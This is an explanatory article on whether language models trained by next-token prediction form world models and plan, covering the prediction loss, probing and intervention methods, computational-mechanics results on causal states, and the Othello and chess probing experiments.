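# Does next-token prediction produce models of the world, and is that planning?

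## What are next-token prediction, a world model and planning?

Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to each possible next item in a sequence, given the items before it. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do this task on an enormous amount of text. A world model is, roughly, an internal representation of whatever produced the sequence. For text, that means the people, places, rules and events that led to it. Planning is choosing an action because of the outcome it would have.

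Researchers disagree about whether training on prediction produces world models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that it does, because text is "a projection of the world" and a network that learns to predict text therefore also learns about the world. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell contrasts this with the view of researchers such as Subbarao Kambhampati, who attribute language models' successes to approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The dispute is partly about facts about networks and partly about words, since a network can have a world model in one common sense of the phrase but not in another.

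### Tokens and the prediction loss

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the start of a text, a model outputs a probability that each token in its fixed vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

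Training compares these numbers with the token that actually came next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it continues with "that". The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The loss at that position doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens.

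The training program averages the loss over all the positions in a batch of text, then changes the network's parameters (the numbers that determine what it computes) slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Training consists entirely of repeating this step over the whole body of text. Nobody labels the sentences or explains what they are about, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text.

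During training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, even where it had given them a low probability. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. To generate new text, the program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model predicts partly from its own earlier outputs.

Commercial assistants also go through further training. Developers first train them on examples of instructions with good responses, using the same loss. They then train them on people's preferences between responses, often by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Evidence about a finished assistant therefore may not show what next-token prediction alone produces.

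### The transformer and its residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers. The network starts by turning each token into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position:

new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

Attention moves information between positions. In a language model, it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the tenth token can take in information from the first nine but not from the eleventh. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

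The vector that the network carries from layer to layer at each position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes it as a shared communication channel that every component reads from and writes to. Components write by adding to the vector, so at any layer it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers below have written. Information from an early layer can therefore stay available to a much later one.

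This design has no part reserved for facts about the world, and the loss does not require one, so researchers have to examine the residual stream to find out whether it holds such facts. If it does, training put them there, either because they helped with prediction or as a by-product.

### Probes and interventions

The usual tool is a probe, a simple function fitted to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. Suppose a network reads short stories in which a key lies in one of several boxes. A researcher collects the residual-stream vectors from many such stories, records which box holds the key in each, and fits a linear function to predict the box from the vector. High accuracy on new stories shows that the vectors contain the key's location in a form that a simple function can extract.

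The probe should be simple because a powerful enough one could work out the answer itself from partial information in the vector. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher fits the same kind of probe to random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting this difference, called selectivity. A probe that scored 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones would be poor evidence that the network represents the answer.

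Even a perfect and selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a toy network that adds three numbers. Its three internal values are the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. Given 2, 3 and 4, these values are 5, 9 and 4. The output depends only on the second value, so it would still be 9 if the 5 were replaced with 100. Someone who found the 5 and the 4 with probes could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

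The same thing happens in networks that were not built to demonstrate it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties incidentally, and that networks with less internal capacity were less prone to do so. The information may also have been in the input already. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear representation of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. They count a representation as learned only if no comparably simple function could extract the same information directly from the input.

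To test whether a network uses information it represents, researchers change its internal activity and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. For example, Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the neuron as a small model of the reviewer's state of mind that affects the output but does not by itself determine the next character.

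Other interventions remove or swap information. If a probe for a yes-or-no property reads along a direction w in the vector h, a researcher can delete the component of h that lies along w,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and measure what the network can no longer do. Or the researcher can record that component while the network reads one story and insert it while the network reads another. If the key is in Box A in the story on the page and the inserted component comes from a story with the key in Box C, a network that uses the representation should shift its answer towards C.

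Intervention results can also be misread. A network may hold the same information in several places, so an unchanged output after a deletion does not prove that the deleted copy was unused. A changed output does not prove use either, because a deletion can damage neighbouring information, and an inserted vector can affect the output through a route the network does not ordinarily use. Still, an intervention that produces the specific change predicted in advance is much better evidence of use than any probe score.

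### Three strengths of "world model"

When people say a network has a world model, they may mean any of three things, which the story of the key illustrates. The weakest claim is readable state, meaning that a probe can recover from the network that the key is in Box A. A stronger claim adds dynamics, meaning that the network also represents how states change, for instance that moving the key to Box C takes it out of Box A and leaves everything else in place. The strongest claim adds use, meaning that the network computes its output from these representations, so altering them changes what it writes about the key.

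In what follows, "world model" without a qualifier has the strongest sense: an internal representation of the states of the hidden process and how they change, which the system uses in computing its output. The hidden process is whatever produced the observed sequence, including the states and rules that the observer does not see. (Where the observations leave the state uncertain, the best available representation is a probability distribution over states, a belief state.)

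A representation can let us read facts about the current state without containing enough information to predict how that state will change. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) compares two summaries of a scene with objects in boxes. One records where each object is, and the other records only how many objects each box holds. The counts are enough to answer questions about counting, but not to predict what will happen when someone moves a key, because they do not record which box the key is in.

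Models also differ in how much of a system's dynamics they capture. Mitchell reports a scale proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, illustrated with the solar system. A look-up table stores answers to fixed questions. A map shows where the planets are. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, shows where they will be tomorrow. A simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. An orrery meets the definition above, at least for the questions it can answer. The scale does not cover how a model is used, but Mitchell observes that all these models are tools that need a user to consult them, and that what plays the user's part inside a brain or a machine is poorly understood. Researchers use interventions to study this question in networks.

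Researchers use "world model" in more than one of these senses. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a "small-scale model" of reality, and several research communities have since developed the idea in different ways. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires that the state be readable from the model and, in its causal version, that the model use it. They deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work. The sentiment neuron meets their definition although it represents no dynamics.

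In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means a whole component of a system. Ha and Schmidhuber, in *World Models* (2018), first trained a large network to represent and predict a game environment, then trained a small controller to act with its help. A later survey, also titled *World Models* (2026), defines the term partly by how the future depends on an agent's actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that such a network can predict well without containing a world model in their sense. In their extreme example, a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board with perfect accuracy from a stored table of move sequences, yet contain nothing that anyone would want to call a model of the game.

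World Labs, a company that builds systems for generating three-dimensional scenes, uses the term "world model" most broadly. Its *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) includes renderers, which output images; simulators, which output states; and planners, which output actions. Some world models therefore plan by definition, which leaves nothing to investigate. Because researchers use the term differently, their results do not build on one another. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task, so progress by one measure is little evidence of progress by the other.

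### Planning

"Planning" has a fairly settled meaning in control theory and reinforcement learning. *Back to the Future* (2025), a study of how people produce sentences, summarises it as simulating what would follow from each candidate action and choosing the one with the highest expected return. The working definition here keeps the structure of that idea without requiring the arithmetic. A system plans when it has

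1. alternatives, meaning two or more actions that it could take;
2. a represented outcome for each alternative it considers;
3. an evaluation of those outcomes;
4. a selection that depends on the evaluation, so that a different evaluation could have led to a different action.

A weather forecaster can have a world model without planning. Estimating a 60% chance of rain may take a very detailed model of the atmosphere, but the forecaster doesn't choose whether it rains, and hoping for a dry day is no reason to lower the estimate. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, by contrast, is choosing between actions.

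The person with the umbrella has two possible actions and must compare their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* does this by calculating each action's expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added together. It repeats the calculation with a second set of values, and we can think of the two sets as belonging to two different walkers.

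| | Rain (60%) | No rain (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First walker takes umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First walker leaves it | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second walker takes umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second walker leaves it | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

Both walkers accept the same forecast and rank the outcomes in the same order: staying dry without carrying an umbrella is best, staying dry with one is next, and getting wet is worst. Yet the first should take the umbrella and the second should leave it, because the second minds getting wet less. No improvement in the forecaster's model of the atmosphere could settle the choice for them, because it also depends on how much each walker minds getting wet.

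A walker can also plan with a very poor world model, based on one glance at the sky. Someone who takes an umbrella every morning out of habit is not planning, although on a wet day their behaviour would look exactly the same. To tell the two cases apart, we have to change the outcomes or their value and check whether the choice changes accordingly.

Work on language models often uses "planning" for something less demanding. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examines how far ahead a model's computation accounts for later tokens and whether it keeps alternative correct continuations available. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) require an internal representation of a later token that is active early and changes the tokens leading up to it. Both papers concern lookahead, the representation of a later output or state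 before it occurs. Lookahead is necessary for planning but not sufficient. For example, a network satisfies Nainani and colleagues' definition if it represents a rhyme word at the start of a line and that representation causes the next words to lead up to it, even if the network never compared that word with another.

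## Why should good prediction call for a model of what produced the data?

The first reason to expect a world model is that a very good predictor of text would have to get so much right. In the 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. Sutskever thought it could. He argued that to predict the next token well, you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". In his view, people's words come from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor of the words could deduce those too, and could then guess what someone wiser than anyone in its data would do. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), a talk, he called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding".

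In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, credits Sutskever with the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". He adds that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it was. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as 8633, 89, 97. Whoever made the list only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factorise it to predict the next number. Similarly, people make slips of the tongue without effort, but predicting a slip takes detailed knowledge of the speaker. The results section of a scientific paper only has to report what happened in a laboratory, which perhaps nobody could have predicted.

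Yudkowsky contrasts this with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real examples. Such a network could start from primes it generated and multiply them, because its output only has to be realistic, but a next-token predictor has to give high probability to the particular number in the text.

One reader of the post pointed out that the argument concerns the training task and doesn't imply that the trained network is a predictor in any deeper sense. Others asked what "harder than being an actual human" means when the post doesn't specify a level of performance. People also predict the signals from their own retinas imperfectly, and a more capable human would do better. A later reviewer concluded that Yudkowsky had settled in the comments for a narrower claim, that being human isn't enough to do the task perfectly. That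 claim is enough for the argument about world models, which depends on what the lowest possible loss requires.

### What minimises the loss

Let h be the tokens so far, P(x | h) the true probability that token x comes next, and Q(x | h) the probability that the model gives it. The true probability here is the share of cases in which x would follow h, over everything the source might produce. The model's average loss after h is

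L(h) = −Σ P(x | h) log Q(x | h)

where the sum runs over all tokens x. Adding and subtracting the same sum with log P in place of log Q splits this into two parts:

L(h) = −Σ P(x | h) log P(x | h) + Σ P(x | h) log [P(x | h) / Q(x | h)]

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable the token is to someone who knows the true probabilities. This entropy depends only on the data. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the truth. It is never negative, and is zero only when Q equals P for every token.

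For a fair coin, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.92, and the extra 0.22 is the divergence. Compared with a model that gives heads 0.5, its loss is lower on heads but higher by a larger amount on tails. Only a probability of 0.5 removes the excess.

Over a long text, the entropies and the divergences each add up from token to token, with each history weighted by how often it occurs. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss only if it has the right probabilities after every history the source can produce. That lowest loss, averaged per token over a long stationary sequence, is the source's entropy rate. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) notes that this rate is a lower bound on the error of even an optimal predictor.

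The entropy term also limits how much a predictor can learn about the source of its data. Yudkowsky imagines a person making up nonsense words and a mind that gives the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20% after reading everything the person has posted online. An ideal predictor would use any trace of the habit behind "mongo" in the person's earlier words. If there is none, it would spread its probability over many nonsense words, and more intelligence would not lower the loss further.

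A table with the right next-token probabilities for every history would minimise the loss without modelling a hidden process, but for text it would be far too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible histories of just ten tokens. Almost every history a model meets is new, so it has to treat some histories alike and others differently. The mathematics of hidden Markov models shows which ones an optimal predictor can treat alike.

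### Hidden states and beliefs

A hidden Markov model is a process whose states an observer can't see. At each step it emits a token and moves to a state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each token x has a table T(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i will emit x and move to state j.

The restriction to such processes excludes less than it may seem to. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a hidden Markov model can represent any source of token sequences if it may have infinitely many states and probabilities that change over time. For instance, a source of correctly matched brackets needs infinitely many states to track how many brackets are open.

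An observer who knows the tables still has to work out which state the process is in. The observer's belief state is a row of probabilities η, one for each hidden state. After the token x, the new belief is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator gives, for each state j, the probability that the process emitted x and is now in j. The denominator adds these up, which gives the total probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs sum to one. This is Bayes' rule with a step added for the movement of the process.

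Shai and colleagues illustrate the rule with a process that repeatedly emits 0, 1 and a random bit, in that order. It has three hidden states, named here Zero, One and Random after what the process will emit next. From Zero it emits 0 and moves to One. From One it emits 1 and moves to Random. From Random it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to Zero. An observer who arrives at an unknown moment starts by assigning each state a probability of one third.

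Suppose the observer sees 1. The process could have been in One, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and would now be in Random. Or it could have been in Random, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and would now be in Zero. It can't have been in Zero. These probabilities add up to 1/2, and dividing each by 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 in Random and 1/3 in Zero.

Now the observer sees 0. If the process was in Zero (probability 1/3), it was certain to emit 0 and move to One, so One has weight 1/3. If it was in Random (probability 2/3), it had a 1/2 chance of emitting 0 and moving to Zero, so Zero has weight 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The weights are equal, so after "10" the observer believes that the process is in Zero or One with probability 1/2 each.

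If the tokens had arrived in the other order, 0 and then 1, the observer would have ended up certain of the state. After the 0, the observer assigns probability 2/3 to One and 1/3 to Zero. Of those two states, only One can emit a 1, and it always leads to Random, so after "01" the process must be in Random. The table lists these beliefs and a few others.

| Tokens seen | Belief in Zero | Belief in One | Belief in Random | Probability that 0 comes next |
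|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "10" and after "01", the next token is 0 with probability one half, but for different reasons. After "10", the observer doesn't know where the process is in its cycle, while after "01" the observer knows where it is and the next bit is random. If 0 comes next in both cases, the token after "100" is certain to be 1 and the token after "010" is certain to be 0.

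The writer janus describes the objective of predictive training as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution" (quoted in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*). For this small process, the update rule carries out that inference exactly.

### Why the next token brings in all the later ones

A predictor that made only one prediction, after "10" or "01", could treat the two histories as the same without increasing its loss. But merging them would increase its loss if it had to continue through the sequence. The two histories are equally likely, so if another 0 followed, a predictor that had merged them could do no better than give each token a probability of one half. Its average loss on that prediction would be ln 2, while a predictor that had kept them separate would have zero loss.

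The same reasoning works for any process. The probability of a whole continuation is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁x₂…xₖ | h) = P(x₁ | h) × P(x₂ | h x₁) × … × P(xₖ | h x₁…xₖ₋₁)

If two histories give different probabilities to some continuation, of any length, they must also give different next-token probabilities at some point along it, because the probability of a continuation is the product of its next-token probabilities. An optimal predictor has to get both histories' probabilities right at that point, so the information it carries forward must still distinguish the two histories there.

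A network that keeps only a running summary of the text must have the distinction in that summary from the start. In *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, Feng and Meng (2026) state that if two histories of the same length put such a network in the same state, it will be in the same state after every continuation they share. Information the network drops is therefore lost for the rest of the sequence.

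A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens at each position, so it doesn't need to keep a running summary of them as a recurrent network does. It could treat "10" and "01" alike at one position and work out the difference at the next. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to recurrent networks and that its implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They hypothesize that a transformer which predicts as well as possible will have the information about the whole future somewhere in its layers at every position. The mathematics alone guarantees only that such a transformer can distinguish "10" from "01" by the time the difference affects a prediction.

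### Causal states

In general, a predictor can treat two pasts alike if they give the same probabilities to every possible future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group such pasts together and call each group a causal state. A fair coin has one causal state, since past flips don't affect future ones. A sequence that alternates strictly between A and B has two. The 0-1-random process has three for an observer who knows the current position in the cycle, plus some temporary ones for an observer who is still working it out.

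The causal state and the next token together determine the next causal state. If two pasts give the same probabilities for all futures, they still do after the same token is added to both. A predictor can therefore update the causal state with each new token without rereading the earlier ones.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states are the best possible summary of the past, in three respects.

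Causal states are sufficient, meaning that someone who knows the current causal state can predict the future as well as someone who knows the entire past. This follows from the definition, because all the pasts grouped into one causal state give the same predictions about the future.

They are also minimal. Suppose that another way of grouping pasts predicts equally well, but that one of its groups contains pasts from two causal states. The forecast from that group would have to be a blend of two different distributions, and a blend is more uncertain than its ingredients are on average. So the grouping would predict less well after all. Every group in an equally good scheme must therefore lie inside a single causal state, and a scheme can differ from the causal states only by making distinctions that don't help. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the memory that a scheme needs by the entropy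 of its states,

C = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is how often the process is in state s. No scheme that predicts optimally has a smaller C than the causal states. The alternating sequence needs 1 bit, and the 0-1-random process in the long run needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

Finally, they are unique. Any scheme that predicts equally well with equally little memory sorts histories into the same groups, though it may label the groups differently. The only exceptions are histories with probability zero.

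The minimality result assumes that the goal is to predict futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) note in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* that a coarser grouping may be enough for someone who wants to predict only the next few tokens. Next-token training still requires the finer grouping, because it covers every position, and a predictor that carries its state forward needs to keep at each position the distinctions that will matter later.

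Two pasts that lead to the same belief about the hidden process imply the same future, so they belong to the same causal state. Pasts in the same causal state also lead to the same belief if the description of the hidden process has nothing redundant in it. For a process like 0-1-random, then, an optimal predictor that carries its state forward has to separate histories exactly as a Bayesian observer inferring the hidden states would. The precise version of Sutskever's claim is that a system trained only on tokens must, at the optimum, track something equivalent to beliefs about states it has never seen.

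### Why predicting can take more states than generating

The 0-1-random process has three states, but an observer who starts out not knowing the current state can pass through seven different beliefs about it. Three are certainties. In the other four, the observer has only partial knowledge because they are still working out which state the process is in.

In this example the observer is certain after at most three tokens. More often, the observer never becomes certain. Feng and Meng describe an alarm with two hidden regimes, a quiet one in which it sounds 10% of the time and a noisy one in which it sounds 90% of the time. At each step the regime has a one-in-five chance of switching. An observer who starts at even odds and hears the alarm will assign probability 0.74 to the noisy regime at the next step. This rises to 0.777 after a second alarm and 0.782 after a third. Each longer run of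 alarms gives a slightly different belief, so an exact predictor of this two-state process needs infinitely many states.

This is the usual situation. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, report that even simple generators with finitely many states typically produce sequences that require uncountably many features to predict optimally. Approximate prediction takes much less memory. Feng and Meng prove that for processes like the alarm, an observer can round its beliefs after every token and still answer any question about the future to within an error ε, using a number of bits that grows only like log(1/ε). The chance of a switch makes old evidence less relevant, so old rounding errors also fade.

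The gap between predicting and generating also appears when we measure average memory instead of counting states. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a mouse that has to generate an escape path and a fox that has to predict it. One of the paper's examples is a nearly fair coin. If each toss differs from the one before with probability 0.45, a predictor must remember the last toss, which takes one full bit. An earlier model by Wolfgang Löhr generates the same sequence by tossing a fresh fair coin 90% of the time and repeating the last result otherwise. It is usually in the "toss a fair coin" state, so it needs only about 0.57 bits of memory on average. Ruebeck and colleagues constructed a generator that needs even less.

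That saving depends on the generator having hidden information, since nobody watching the tosses can tell which were repeats. A language model generating text has no such hidden information if its state depends only on the prompt and the tokens it has written. Feng and Meng show that for such a model, generating can require more memory than answering questions about the future. Small errors in its next-token probabilities accumulate, so it can need on the order of log(T/ε) bits of memory to keep the total error over T tokens below ε. The dependence on T disappears if the model can keep a private random state, or if we measure the error per token, as the training loss does.

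These results support Yudkowsky's distinction between predictors and generators in one respect, since a predictor must infer the state that the source is already in. But they concern memory, while his example of the primes concerns computation. The product 8633 determines its factors, so someone who has read it already has all the information needed to find them. The theorems set no limit on computation, so they show what the best possible predictor would distinguish, but not whether any real network could do the calculation.

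### How far the argument reaches

Real networks don't reach the minimum, and predictors that come close to it can be very different from the optimal one. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) studies predictors that look only at the last few observations. For a hidden Markov model with n states, the best predictor of this kind comes within an average divergence of ε from the optimum if it looks at the last (log n)/ε observations. For a process with a million hidden states and an ε of 0.1, that is about 138 observations, even if the process has dependencies that span far longer.

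Events before the window can't keep causing large prediction errors, because each token they make surprising reveals some of the missing information and then becomes part of the window. There are at most log n units of information to reveal, so large errors of this kind must be rare. Sharan and colleagues conclude that average error is a poor measure where long-range structure matters, as in a story whose point doesn't lie in any short passage. Language models are nevertheless trained on average error, so a model can have a low average loss and still miss parts of the hidden process that rarely affect the next token.

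Learning to predict from even a short window can take a huge amount of data. With only two possible tokens, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ different windows of length 138, and a predictor that counts what followed each one would need more data than that. A description in terms of hidden states is far smaller, so limited data is a reason to look for one. But a learner may not be able to find it. Sharan and colleagues show that for some families of hidden Markov models, assuming a certain mathematical problem is as hard as it appears, no efficient method can predict well with much less data than counting needs.

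Other processes are easier to predict. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (Han, Jiang and Wu, 2024) gives an efficient prediction method for hidden Markov models with a bounded number of states and tokens. Its excess loss shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is now the number of observations. The best earlier guarantee, which came from short windows, shrank only in proportion to 1/log n. Ignoring constants, these are about 0.00001 and 0.07 after a million observations.

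A predictor with limited capacity has to approximate even when data is plentiful. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, observe that most processes have infinitely many causal states, so a real predictor has to use features that predict nearly as well. For natural language or a realistic board game, Shai and colleagues expect the full set of beliefs to need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network would have to compress them, and the theorems about exact optimality don't determine what it should discard. It will presumably discard whatever raises the loss least when removed, which may include facts that people consider important.

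Shalizi and Crutchfield's uniqueness theorem also allows an optimal predictor to treat histories of zero probability in any way, since the source never produces them and they add nothing to the loss. A predictor could therefore be perfect on its source and behave arbitrarily out of distribution. The theorems assume that the process is stationary, with the same statistics at all times, and that the exact probabilities are known. Neither assumption holds for a network learning from a finite collection of human writing.

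Even a perfect predictor wouldn't have identified the process that produced its data, because infinitely many hidden Markov models generate any given sequence of observations with the same probabilities. A series of fair coin tosses could come from one coin or from two fair coins used in turn, and no record of heads and tails would show which. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help. One of the processes that Ruebeck and colleagues studied has two different smallest generators, and no observations could distinguish them. The observations do determine the set of causal states, which are facts about how pasts relate to futures.

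The word "causal" promises more than those states deliver. Shalizi and Crutchfield say openly that they use it in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event causes another if the other regularly follows. A predictor trained on a weather diary would learn that storms follow a falling barometer. It could predict every entry correctly without representing the fact that pushing the needle down doesn't bring a storm, unless somebody in the diary had tried it. So "the underlying reality" in Sutskever's claim has to mean the part of reality that makes a difference to the text. For text as varied as the internet's, which includes accounts of countless experiments, that part may be very large. (Whether networks find compact physical laws when they learn to predict orbits is a separate, experimental question.)

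Finally, the theorems establish which histories a predictor must tell apart, but not how it must represent the difference. It could scramble the causal states into a code that no simple probe could read and still predict just as well. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand to predict a sequence of two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 only if the first two differ. It predicts the sequence as well as possible, yet it doesn't represent the probabilities of the hidden states in linear form. So if a probe does find them in linear form in a trained network, we learn something about what training produces that we couldn't have deduced from the loss.

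## Do trained predictors represent the hidden process?

Board games are a good way to test whether trained networks represent a hidden process, because researchers can work out the true state after every move. A game's transcript lists the moves but not the board, so a network that is given only transcripts has to infer the position to predict which moves are legal.

### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so finding its current colour from the list of moves takes a long calculation.

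In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token named one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network had eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and nothing in its input indicated that the squares form a grid. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

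They then fitted probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misread at least 20% of squares, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer misread only 1.7% at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe misread about 25% on the untrained network, which also carries traces of the moves. This suggests that the probe wasn't simply working out the board from those traces by itself.

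In the most important test, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted both missed legal moves and included illegal ones as errors. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. In a second set of tests, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on altered boards that no legal game could produce, so memorised games can't explain that result.

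In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour, while the network encodes whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so no single direction in the residual stream represents black. The best linear probe for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for colour stayed at about 75%. The relative encoding suits the task because the rule for trapping discs is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

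This made the interventions much simpler. To change the owner of a disc, Nanda and colleagues added one vector to the residual stream at each layer, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it for one flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board with that flip undone. So the network represents something about how the board changes as well as its current state. But it can't update the board one move at a time as a human player would, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

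The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and at least one of them uses the represented board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the network had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet edits to the network's representation of the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average.

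### Chess and the strength of the players

Random games are unusually good training data for learning the board because they cover positions that no sensible player would reach. Li and colleagues also trained a network on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games and kept the rest for testing. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and even the better probes misclassified more than 9% of the squares. Attempts to edit the board in a network trained on human games had also worked poorly, which raised the possibility that world models appear only in networks trained on huge artificial datasets.

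Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset had been too small. He trained transformers with 25 and 50 million parameters on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The networks predicted each game character by character, so they had to learn even that "Nf3" is a knight's move. The larger one produced legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

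Linear probes identified the contents of a square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy. Probes on an untrained network reached 74.7%, since many squares are easy to guess. Karvonen then deleted a piece that the network was about to move from the network's representation of the board, without changing the transcript. Before the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because it kept trying to move the missing piece. After the edit, 92% were legal on that board. The edit was less precise than those in Othello because it also blurred the represented positions of other pieces.

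The moves in these games have a hidden cause, the strength of the players. Two players in the same position may choose different moves because one is better, so a predictor that can estimate a player's strength can predict their moves more accurately. Karvonen fitted a linear probe to the network to distinguish players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. The transcripts given to the network included no ratings, so it had inferred something about the players from their moves.

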